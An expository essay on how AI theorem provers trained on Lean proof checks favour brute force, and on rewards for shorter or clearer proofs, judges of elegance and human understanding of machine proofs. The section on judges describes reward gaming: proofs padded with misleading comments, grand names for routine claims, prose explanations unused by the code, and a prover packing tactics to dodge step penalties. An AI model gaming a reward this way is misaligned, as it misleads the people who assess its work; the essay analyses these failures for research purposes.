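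Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, suggest this explanation for the brute force they saw when seven older models attempted 478 mathematical and logical puzzles. All seven sometimes used guess-and-check or exhaustive search, even on puzzles with a human solution that needed neither. Han and colleagues didn't test the explanation, and one of their comparisons fits it poorly. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with rewards for correct final answers, used brute force much less than a small model trained to imitate R1. Size may explain that difference, but the reward had at least not made R1 unusually dependent on search.

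Han and colleagues also found that models used brute force more often on puzzles whose human solutions they couldn't summarize accurately. A model that doesn't understand the clever solution has little choice but to search. This probably explains some of the brute force in weaker models, but it is less likely to explain GPT-5.4's, since GPT-5.4 solved just as many ProofRank problems when asked to calculate less.

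Another possibility is that the models are imitating people. Contest forums and training books contain plenty of coordinate solutions, which may be easier to learn from than traditional ones because the text gives every step without relying on a diagram. But imitation alone doesn't explain why the models use coordinates more than the human solutions in Liang, Sun and colleagues' collection do. The researchers suggest that both the training data and the training objectives may reinforce algebraic habits, but they don't separate the two effects.

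Models may also calculate because training has taught them to avoid arguments that often have gaps. Such gaps are easy to leave in traditional geometry. In the Euclid study, experts confirmed 26 errors in Opus's first attempts, and 11 of them were contradictions about where points, lines or angles lay. ProofRank contains a similar hint. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect solutions in the comparison, the five most accurate models all did worse on computational ease, because many of the incorrect solutions they were now compared against were simple, high-level arguments. If a model's conceptual arguments fail more often than its calculations, any reward for correctness will favor calculation.

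Some of those wrong solutions contained little calculation because they left out necessary work, so the comparison exaggerates the risk of a conceptual approach. Liang, Sun and colleagues found some contrary evidence when they gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, strategy hints taken from either human or machine solutions to similar problems. The human hints helped most in geometry and combinatorics, while the machine hints helped less and sometimes did harm. In those subjects, the model could evidently carry out some approaches that it wouldn't have chosen on its own.

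The remaining explanation is that Lean influenced these models too. Developers rarely publish everything that goes into a general-purpose model, and the same companies often work on formal proof. Any of these models may have trained on Lean code, on the results of Lean's proof checks, or on prose written by another model that had, so they are not a clean control group. Brute force in their prose makes it likely that other causes exist, but it doesn't rule out some influence from Lean.

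DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest rating for computational ease in ProofRank. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a score of 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam for a setup that combined informal reasoning with formal verification, but that score doesn't establish that DeepSeek used proof checks as a training reward. If it did, the checks didn't prevent the model from writing the least computation-heavy prose in the comparison. The report also mentions length penalties during reinforcement learning, which might have encouraged lighter proofs for reasons unrelated to Lean.

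## Rewarding shorter or clearer proofs

Lean gives all accepted proofs the same verdict, but developers can reward some more than others. Length is the obvious criterion because a program can measure it instantly. Clarity and insight are closer to what mathematicians want, but someone or something has to judge them during training.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

ProofOptimizer, the system that Gu and colleagues built, takes a finished Lean proof and looks for a shorter proof of the same theorem. It measures length in Lean tokens (names, numbers and symbols) and ignores comments. It works in three steps:

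1. A linter, a program that looks for known faults in code, deletes tactics that do nothing.
2. A language model with seven billion parameters proposes shorter versions, and Lean rejects any that don't prove the theorem.
3. The system feeds the shortest valid version back to the model and repeats the process, for eight rounds in the main experiments.

To get proofs to practice on, Gu and colleagues broke the solutions of existing problems into steps, turned each step into a theorem, and had Goedel-Prover-V2 prove about 145,000 of them. One version of the model learned by expert iteration. It proposed four rewrites of each proof, and the developers trained it on the shortest valid one if that was at least 20% shorter than the original. Another version went on to reinforcement learning, with the reward

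R = (|x| − |y|)/|x|,

where |x| is the length of the original proof and |y| the length of the rewrite. (The paper prints the formula with its sign reversed.) Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 earns 0.75, while an invalid or longer rewrite earns nothing.

Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, this one still separates the attempts when all of them pass. GRPO can then exaggerate trivial differences, because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight valid rewrites have 20 tokens and the other has 19. The shortest gets an adjusted score of about +2.6, the same as it would get with 10 tokens. Gu and colleagues leave out the division, so if the original had 100 tokens, the 19-token rewrite gets only about +0.009.

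The test proofs came from Goedel-Prover-V2. Eight rounds with the expert-iteration model cut the average length from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. Individual proofs shrank by an average of 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. Total length fell less, by 78% and 45%, because long proofs were harder to shorten. The linter alone shortened proofs by an average of only 9.2% and 7.4%.

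ProofOptimizer also shortened Seed-Prover's proofs of four problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by 44% to 54%. Each proof consists of 14 to 88 separate theorems. The system rewrote the proof of each theorem but kept its statement, so it could shorten individual steps but couldn't replace Seed-Prover's overall plan with a better one.

### Whether the argument changed

Problem A1 of the 1968 Putnam competition asks for a proof that

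∫₀¹ x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) dx = 22/7 − π.

The idea is to divide the polynomials, which turns the fraction into

x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²),

and then integrate term by term. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof did this in 1,097 tokens, many of them spent on showing that the functions are continuous and that the integral splits into parts. ProofOptimizer's version has 76 tokens. It states the identity at the top and leaves nearly everything else to automation. The idea is the same, but a reader can now find it.

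A simpler problem shows how shortening can remove an argument. Given 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19, the task is to show that abc = −56. These are the claims in the original proof, followed by the whole of the shortened one:

```lean
-- Before (214 tokens), showing only the claims
have h₃ : b = a + 6
have h₄ : c = a + 11
have h₅ : a = -4
have h₆ : b = 2
have h₇ : c = 7
have h₈ : a * b * c = -56

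-- After (11 tokens)
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The original is long-winded, but a reader can follow it and learn the values of all three numbers. The short version omits the values b = 2 and c = 7. Neither uses the problem's symmetry. Adding the three equations gives 5(a + b + c) = 25, so a + b + c = 5, and subtracting this from each equation gives 2a = −8, 2b = 4 and 2c = 14.

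In a third example, the shorter proof relies more on brute force. Two positive whole numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, and the task is to show that m + n is at least 72. A person can write m = 8x and n = 8y, where x and y have no common factor and xy = 14. Then x and y must be 1 and 14 or 2 and 7, so the smallest value of m + n is 8 × (2 + 7) = 72.

Goedel-Prover-V2's proof instead assumed that the sum was below 72 and tried all 71 possible values of m. It eliminated 69 of them with a call to `omega`, then tried every n for the other two. ProofOptimizer deleted the `omega` call and split both variables at once, which created 5,041 cases. The proof became much shorter, but its checking time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6, so it would have failed Kim and Yun's 15-second limit.

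Length is a poor measure of insight. The command `interval_cases m <;> interval_cases n` is equally long whether it creates four cases or 5,041, and a bare call to `nlinarith` is a single token. Gu and colleagues note that many miniF2F proofs shrink to one step, typically a call to automation. Rewarding shorter proofs can therefore reinforce the reliance on brute force that pass-or-fail training may have started.

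A reward for shorter proofs also penalizes intermediate claims that a proof uses only once, even when they help a reader. If it scores one theorem at a time, it may penalize general lemmas too, because a lemma can lengthen the first proof that uses it and save space only in later ones. A reward based on the total length of many proofs, with each shared lemma counted once, would give a prover more reason to look for reusable ideas.

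### Training a prover on the shorter proofs

Shorter proofs might still make better training data. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained two copies of the same seven-billion-parameter Lean model to imitate proofs of the same problems. One copy learned from Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and the other from ProofOptimizer's versions of them, which averaged 85.

The model trained on the simplified proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than the one trained on the originals. If that means percentage points, the difference is about five of the test set's 244 problems. Gu and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. The original proofs also caused occasional jumps in the training error, perhaps because some were extremely long. A lower learning rate reduced the jumps but didn't improve accuracy, so the jumps probably don't explain the gap.

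This is modest evidence that removing clutter helps a prover learn, but not that insight does, because the simplified set includes both proofs whose ideas became easier to see and proofs that shrank to a call to automation. Separating the two effects would require training sets of equal length with different kinds of argument.

### Length against checking time

In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) shorten proofs without training the model that rewrites them. They collected more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs and had a language model extract 9,237 rewriting strategies from them. For each new proof, the system retrieves strategies that seem relevant. A general-purpose model (Gemini 3 Flash in the main experiments) then plans the changes, writes them and repairs those that Lean rejects.

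Replacing a redundant case analysis with a library lemma or an automated tactic shortens the proof, but only the lemma is likely to give a reader a reusable idea.

Lean Refactor shortened proofs by an average of 88.4% on miniF2F and 70.4% on PutnamBench, starting from the same proofs as ProofOptimizer. On theorems from Seed-Prover 1.5's solutions to two 2025 Putnam problems, the reduction was 79.3%. It shortened human-written proofs much less than the provers' proofs, cutting those from four research projects by 20% to 34%.

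When Lu and colleagues chose strategies for length alone, checking time on miniF2F rose by an average of 104% per proof, because a few proofs became many times slower. Savings on other proofs still lowered the average time in seconds. Lu and colleagues then reranked the strategies by how much time they had saved on earlier proofs, and the average checking time fell by 30%.

Gu and colleagues found something similar when they had ProofOptimizer minimize Lean's count of computational work instead of length. None of the miniF2F proofs then required more work than before. Their average length was 96 tokens, compared with 75 when the system minimized length.

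A penalty on checking time discourages huge case splits, but like a time limit, it can also penalize a conceptual proof. As another sign of simplification, Lu and colleagues point out that 42% to 67% of the rewritten proofs, depending on the benchmark, relied on fewer other results than the originals. The arguments may have become simpler, or automation may have replaced a cited lemma.

### Small edits and a rule against automation

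*LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that tries to avoid that substitution. The program makes small edits and checks each result with Lean. It deletes unused claims and commands, merges similar claims into a more general one, and tries 15 standard tactics wherever a step closes a goal. A rule prevents it from using automation to replace a step that names a lemma, supplies an explicit term or sets out cases, unless the step is part of a longer block.

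One pass cut the total length of a set of miniF2F proofs by 19.7%, and repeated passes cut it by 27.5%. On 19 PutnamBench proofs, repeated passes raised the reduction from 6.1% to 16.1%. A single pass over part of mathlib shortened the proofs by only 0.27%, as one might expect, since its reviewers already shorten proofs.

| System | Length, miniF2F | Length, PutnamBench | Checking time, miniF2F | Checking time, PutnamBench |
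|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer | −87.9% | −57.2% | +13% | −21% |
| Lean Refactor, chosen for length | −88.4% | −70.4% | +104% | −37% |
| Lean Refactor, chosen for speed | – | – | −30% | −43% |
| LeanPolish, repeated passes | −27.5% | −16.1% | – | – |

The LeanPolish figures measure total length on different samples of proofs, so they can't be compared directly with the averages above. The breakdown of edits by type is more informative. Of 33,286 distinct edits, 51.6% deleted something and 47.6% replaced a tactic. Only 0.8% merged similar claims into a general one, the type closest to finding a lemma, and Bourigault found no overall saving from these merges.

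Bourigault also trained a language model on these edits and let it propose more after LeanPolish had finished. The model had learned from edits that followed the rule, but the combined system accepted any valid edit that made a proof shorter. On AxiomProver's Putnam proofs, 753 of the accepted edits used one of LeanPolish's standard tactics, and 526 of those broke the rule, often by replacing an explicit term with automation.

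When Bourigault enforced the rule, the total reduction fell from 3.65% to 2.38%. LeanPolish had achieved 1.31% by itself, so more than half of the model's contribution had depended on breaking the rule. This is fairly direct evidence that a search for shorter proofs can lead to more use of automation. It doesn't have to, since the same model without this training saved 3.66% when given a few examples, and almost all its edits deleted redundant lines.

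### A cost for every tactic

ProofOptimizer and LeanPolish clean up finished proofs, whereas AlphaProof's reward of −1 for each tactic makes the prover itself favor short ones. The proofs that Hubert and colleagues published as samples often have few steps with a great deal packed into each. One is for Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad, where a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and the task is to show that

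(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two commands. One applies a weighted version of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives

aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

This is a good idea, because it replaces the awkward powers with a polynomial. The other command is a call to `nlinarith`, which has to show that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1.

By hand, one can replace the 1 with (a + b + c + d)³ and use the order of the numbers. Since d ≤ b, for example,

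a²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) ≤ a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d).

Similar bounds hold for the terms with b², c² and d². The four bounds add up to part of the expansion of (a + b + c + d)³, and the leftover terms, such as 6abc, are positive.

AlphaProof's hints to `nlinarith` show none of this. They consist of the inequality already proved and the identity x³ = x · x · x, which is true of any number, for x equal to a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. These identities probably help only because they contain squares, such as (a − b)(a − b), that `nlinarith` can use. The short proof keeps the main idea but hides the rest of the argument, and spelling out the four bounds as separate steps would lower its score.

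Kripner and Straka (2026) built NanoProof, an openly available prover whose search mostly follows AlphaProof's. Its reward also favors proofs whose longest branch is short. NanoProof practices less on theorems it has already proved with one tactic, because no shorter proof is possible. A theorem proved by a single call to `nlinarith` therefore counts as finished, even if a far more illuminating proof exists.

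The penalty doesn't remove every unnecessary tactic either. Kripner and Straka added a step that deletes a tactic whenever the rest of the proof still works without it. In a representative training run, this simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. A prover can also reduce a per-step penalty without doing less work, as Reaper-1 did by packing several tactics into each command.

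### Rewarding the planned lemmas

A reward can also depend on a proof's structure. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to plan a proof as a series of lemmas before writing it in Lean, but its finished proofs often departed from the plan. Early in training, a consistency reward therefore penalized proofs that left out the planned lemmas.

The consistency reward addresses a weakness of pass-or-fail training, which rewards a prover no more for following a good plan than for substituting numbers and calling `omega`, if both work. But the reward is only as good as the plan, which may itself be a list of cases to check. A model could also state every planned lemma and then prove the theorem without using them. A program can detect this by tracing which claims the final result depends on, much as LeanPolish does to find unused ones. Even with the consistency reward, the prover still used brute force in its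 attempts at the 2019 olympiad problem.

A length penalty would work against this reward, because every lemma adds tokens. Developers who want both would have to decide how much extra text a lemma is worth, and that depends on whether the lemma explains anything.

### Asking a judge

Another option is to have a language model or a group of mathematicians compare accepted proofs and reward the more elegant or readable one. Lean would still guarantee correctness, so the judge would only have to assess style. ProofRank's judge usually agreed with human annotators, which suggests that such comparisons are feasible for proofs written in prose.

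Agreement on a sample of ordinary proofs doesn't ensure that a judge will stay reliable as a training reward, because training favors whatever the judge overrates. Suppose that out of every 100 accepted proofs, one contains a better idea and five others only look better. If the judge rewards all six, five-sixths of the rewarded proofs have only cosmetic improvements.

Adding comments is an easy way to make a proof look better, since Lean ignores them. Gu and colleagues print an unintended example, a proof by Goedel-Prover-V2. The theorem assumes b ≥ 1 − a + a² and 1 − a + a² > 3/4, and the goal, b > 3/4, follows immediately. The prover instead assumes b ≤ 3/4, deduces a = 1/2, calculates b = 19/24 and claims a contradiction.

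A comment introduces almost every stage, so the proof looks careful and well organized. One comment misquotes the second fact as "at least 3/4", which makes the detour seem necessary. A judge that reads the comments more closely than the theorem could easily prefer this proof to the one-line alternative. A length reward would do better here because it would favor the shorter proof.

A model could also give impressive names to routine claims, or divide a long calculation into sections with headings. If it writes a prose explanation alongside the Lean proof, the explanation might describe an elegant argument that the code doesn't use. Presentation can sway human judges too, as it did the mathematicians in Mejía Ramos and colleagues' study.

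Some of these tricks are easy to block. Developers could remove comments, replace names with neutral ones and delete unused claims before giving a proof to the judge. Kripner and Straka already rename hypotheses at random, though they do it to vary the training data. Developers could also require the judge to identify which assumption each main step uses and predict what fails without it. Lean could check some of those predictions.

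Such tests would make it harder to pass off decoration as explanation, but they could also penalize helpful names and comments. Developers could therefore reward the argument and its presentation separately. They could then check whether the scores still reflected the quality of the proofs after training by asking mathematicians who did not contribute to the reward to compare proofs of the same theorems from before and after training.

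## Whether any sound proof is good enough for training

Rewarding shorter or clearer proofs is worthwhile only if ordinary accepted proofs aren't good enough to train on. Many developers act as though they are. He and colleagues, for example, aim to raise the success rate of their model's proofs, and every proof that Lean accepts serves that goal equally well.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, defends a broader version of this view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He was answering a declaration in which 25 Fields Medalists criticized AI companies for treating mathematical problems as benchmarks. Nguyen agrees with them that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But mathematicians routinely cite theorems they don't fully understand, and the proof of the classification of finite simple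 groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen therefore thinks that building on verified machine proofs expands the mathematical toolkit.

He was writing about using machine proofs, but the argument also applies to training on them. On this view, a model never learns anything false from a checked proof, and hard problems will force it to find good ideas whatever the reward. Elegance is too subjective to reward, and a model can learn to fake it. If people want an explanation, they can work it out afterwards. How convincing these claims are depends on whether developers want a model that proves more theorems, one that reasons better in ordinary prose, or one that helps people understand mathematics.

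### Proving more theorems

Lean's verdicts have an advantage over rewards for correct final answers, which can reinforce bad reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many regions appear inside a circle when five points are marked on it and every pair is joined by a straight line. With one, two, three and four points, the numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A model that assumes the number always doubles will correctly answer 16 and be rewarded. But six points give at most 31 regions, whereas doubling would give 32. Lean would reject any proof that relied on doubling, so a proof-checked reward would never reinforce that assumption.

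This guarantee covers only the exact statement that Lean checks. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of formal mathematics with language models, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress that a formal statement can have a valid proof and still mistranslate the original problem. This matters to someone who wants to know whether the original claim is true, but a prover in training can learn from mistranslated problems too, as AlphaProof did.

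The bigger problem is that a model also learns which methods to try, so training on a sound proof can encourage a habit that fails on other theorems. Lean can prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 by checking forty cases. That proof is sound, but it can only teach a model to check cases. The model would be no closer to proving that no p larger than 41 makes n² + n + p prime for every n from 0 to p − 2, which is a deep theorem about which number systems have unique factorization.

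Lean's check also discards failed proofs, some of which contain good ideas. The philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) that incorrect proofs have often advanced mathematics, by introducing techniques that work elsewhere or by exposing a gap that others then study. Their examples include claims by Henri Poincaré that were wrong even by his own standards.

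Defenders of the sufficiency view can reply that hard problems will make up for all this. If no amount of case-checking proves a theorem, every accepted proof of it must contain an idea. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers describes experience that lends this some support in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). His group at Cambridge has tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them, but language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. Gowers says the group has had to accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

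So developers evidently don't have to build human methods of discovery into a prover. But the quality of the proofs it learns from may still matter, because the models that Gowers describes had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on Terence Tao's lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, describes how mathematicians rework an important result after someone proves it. They restate it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with a better one and connect it to the rest of the field. Tao argues that AI tools depend on these reworked theories, since they are the tools' training data. A prover that learned mainly from its own accepted proofs would have less and less of this material to draw on.

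Hard problems also help only if the model being trained still tries the necessary method often enough to succeed with it. In the selection model, it may have almost stopped trying that method by the time it reaches those problems.

Still, systems that write Lean have solved all of PutnamBench, and most of the provers whose training is public learned from accepted proofs that were not filtered for insight. If the goal is to prove theorems, any sound proof is probably useful training data. The claim that all sound proofs are equally useful is much harder to defend, because training on simplified proofs brings a small gain and provers can perform worse when their methods become less varied.

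### Reasoning better in prose

To satisfy Lean, a model must learn to state its assumptions, cover every case and leave no gaps. These habits would be useful in prose, where proofs often fail because of a missing step. But a model that has always left the algebra of inequalities to `nlinarith` hasn't practiced writing it out for a reader. AlphaProof's two-command solution to the 2020 olympiad problem, for example, would be incomplete on paper.

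Few published experiments measure whether Lean training helps or harms a model's natural-language reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to a positive result in *Let's Reason Formally*. They argue that it is hard to give a model abilities its base model lacks through reinforcement learning, so knowledge of formal mathematics has to come from somewhere else. Their system adds a second model, specialized in a formal language, to help solve ordinary mathematics problems. It then uses a language model to extract the answer, because formal output is formatted differently from an ordinary solution.

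| | Natural language only | With the formal expert | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.20% | 89.80% | 4.60 |
| AMC | 79.52% | 84.34% | 4.82 |

MATH-500 has 500 problems, so the gain there is 23 problems. The AMC percentages are consistent with a test of 83 problems, where the gain would be only four.

Formal reasoning evidently added something that was missing from the prose. But the system consults the expert while it solves problems, so the gain doesn't show that training on Lean's proof checks makes a model better at prose on its own.

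The evidence of harm is just as indirect. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, Kimina-Prover did worse on ordinary mathematics problems than the general model it came from, but narrow specialization could explain that drop.

Both experiments also count correct final answers and don't assess proofs. Jiang and colleagues warn that formal and informal benchmarks test different things, and that comparisons between models must account for differences in training data, prompts, tools and computing budgets.

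A better experiment would start with three copies of one general-purpose model and give them the same problems and amount of training. Developers would reward one copy for Lean proofs and another for prose proofs that a judge accepts. They would train the third on Lean proofs that mathematicians had selected for their ideas. All three would then write prose proofs of new theorems, and graders who didn't know which copy wrote which proof would assess correctness and reliance on calculation. Only the comparison with the copy trained on selected proofs can test whether any sound proof is good enough. Without such an experiment, there is little reason to be confident that Lean training either improves or damages a model's prose.

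### Giving people understanding

Lean will accept a proof that 48,611 × 7 = 340,277, but no mathematician would learn anything from it. Weatherall and Wolfson use the term "epistemic value" for whatever makes proofs useful to mathematicians, and argue that formal correctness isn't enough to provide it. In their view, the theorem also has to be interesting, meaning it bears on something mathematicians care about, and the proof has to help people understand the subject, typically by showing how the result follows from things they already understand.

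Weatherall and Wolfson argue against the "Standard View", which holds that an ordinary proof is rigorous because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Jeremy Avigad, a prominent defender of that view, agrees that mathematicians value understanding and suggests that formal proofs may offer a different kind of understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that formal proofs can do this, but reply that it would only give proofs another way to be valuable and wouldn't make correctness sufficient.

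However, they go too far in saying that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing. They acknowledge that merely knowing a theorem is true can be valuable if it helps prove other theorems. An incomprehensible proof of a useful lemma could support a theorem whose main argument everyone understands, much as the computer-checked cases support the proof of the four-color theorem. Nguyen is right to make this point about the toolkit.

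Weatherall and Wolfson also think most of a proof's value lies in the work of producing it, such as choosing definitions, making conjectures and developing techniques. They welcome computer assistance with statements that mathematicians already want to prove, as long as people can read the results and learn from them. A pass-or-fail reward tests neither condition. But if most of the value lies in that work, rewarding more elegant proofs wouldn't be enough either, because a machine would still have done the part that teaches people most.

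The Fields medalists' declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), makes a similar argument about the whole profession. Its signatories, including Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new methods, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier work. The signatories warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". The declaration doesn't discuss Lean or training methods, but rewarding a model for accepted proofs directly optimizes for problem-solving rather than understanding.

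More than 7,200 people had signed by September 16, five days after publication, according to the mathematician M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published. Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing output, which universities and journals have rewarded for decades.

Gowers declined to sign partly because he doesn't think understanding is every mathematician's main goal. He describes a spectrum between those who want to understand concepts in order to solve problems and those who solve problems in order to understand concepts, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. A brute-force proof is less disappointing to someone who mainly wants the answer.

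Tao explains that solving problems, building theories and training students used to go together, so progress on one was a reasonable measure of progress on the others. Optimizing heavily for one of them can break that connection. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the target is the number of solutions, people and machines will produce wrong ones. Checking removes the wrong solutions but still allows correct proofs that nobody understands. Lean helps only with the checking, so someone still has to explain each result clearly, and other mathematicians have to digest it, accept it and eventually work it into the standard account of the field.

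Someone could accept all of this and still oppose rewards for elegance or clarity, because taste varies and models learn to exploit whoever judges them. Tao's essay partly supports that position. He calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification, and he thinks writers can polish a proof too much. People who struggle with part of an argument tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Heavy polishing can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so the proof reads smoothly but readers learn less from it. A judge asked to reward readability might well prefer the polished version.

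These are good reasons to be careful with such rewards, but sound proofs still differ in quality. When Mejía Ramos and colleagues asked mathematicians which of two proofs explained a result better, the mathematicians largely agreed with one another. Counting accepted proofs isn't neutral either, because a developer can raise the count indefinitely with proofs that nobody can explain.

Tao's own test is whether the authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about their result. If no human can explain a proof, he regards it as incomplete even after formal verification. That test would be hard to pass with decoration alone, but it is far too slow to use as a training reward. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, would instead change the incentives for people. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations",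 comparable to what mathematicians have traditionally received for proving open problems.

### Explaining a result afterwards

How a prover writes matters much less if people can always extract an explanation later. Formalization has sometimes helped them do so. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) describes a 2019 proof by Scholze that was so complicated he struggled to tell whether it was correct. A team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz confirmed the result by formalizing the proof in Lean, and found a cleaner proof in the process. Kevin Buzzard, one of Lean's best-known advocates, says that using it "forces you to think about mathematics in the right way".

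In that project, though, people wrote the Lean and learned from doing so. They get much less such practice when a model writes it. In the same article, the historian Stephanie Dick also worries that using Lean could lead mathematicians, without their noticing, toward concepts that are easier to formalize.

The Jacobian conjecture is a better test of whether people can explain what a machine has found. It concerns maps that turn n complex numbers into n others using polynomials. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, one can reverse the map near any point. The conjecture says that the map then has an inverse that works everywhere. In July 2026, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's general-purpose model Fable 5.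 It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this was quick. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Lean verifications appeared the same day.

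Understanding it was harder. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao wrote that the formula looks like a "massive miracle". For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to vanish, but three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao gives 1,299 and 120, but the first number seems to be a slip and the second counts only one polynomial.) He concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. A reader can't tell from the formula what idea led to it.

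The explanation starts with the multiplication map, which sends a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et² to the cubic polynomial LQ.

1. A cubic with three different linear factors splits into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, apart from rescaling. Three different pairs therefore have the same product, and the map has no inverse.
2. If L and Q have no root in common, one can still reverse the map nearby. A small change in the product moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to L.
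3. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. To rule this out, Tao requires a quantity called the resultant, which is zero when L and Q share a root, to equal 1. This also keeps their roots apart.
4. The pairs began with five coefficients, and the resultant condition leaves four dimensions. Keeping only the products in which s²t has coefficient 1 leaves three.
5. A calculation shows that three freely chosen numbers describe all the remaining pairs, with polynomial formulas in both directions. Written in those numbers, the multiplication map is essentially Alpöge's counterexample.

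Working backwards through Tao's formulas, one finds that the three points above correspond to the three ways of splitting

t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

The apparent coincidence between three odd-looking points is now to be expected. This argument is insightful by the working definition used so far, because it identifies the feature of the map that explains the result, and one can try the same construction on other polynomials.

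Others had already explained the counterexample geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation with less algebraic geometry, using methods from analysis, his own field, for the final calculation. He posted it the day after the announcement, and he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. He had no completely satisfactory geometric reason why the calculation works for only one of the three essentially different ways to cut the four dimensions down to three. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, took another approach and could explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

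This strongly supports the idea that explanation can come later, since people had worked out most of the reason within about a day. But the conditions were unusually good, because the counterexample fits in three lines and settled a famous question that leading mathematicians immediately wanted to understand. Most machine-written proofs are longer and attract far less attention. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao predicts that proofs will accumulate faster than people can check, write up and digest them. The database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them.

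AI may also speed up this work, as the chatbot did for Tao. In the First Proof project, experts judged solutions by four AI systems to ten research-level problems on correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system earned a passing grade. A developer could then train a prover on the explained version of a result as well as on the original.

For some proofs, however, explaining the theorem requires a different argument. AxiomProver's bookkeeping for Putnam problem B4, for example, contains nothing like the human picture proof, so anyone who wants to understand why the bound holds would do better to start again from the problem.
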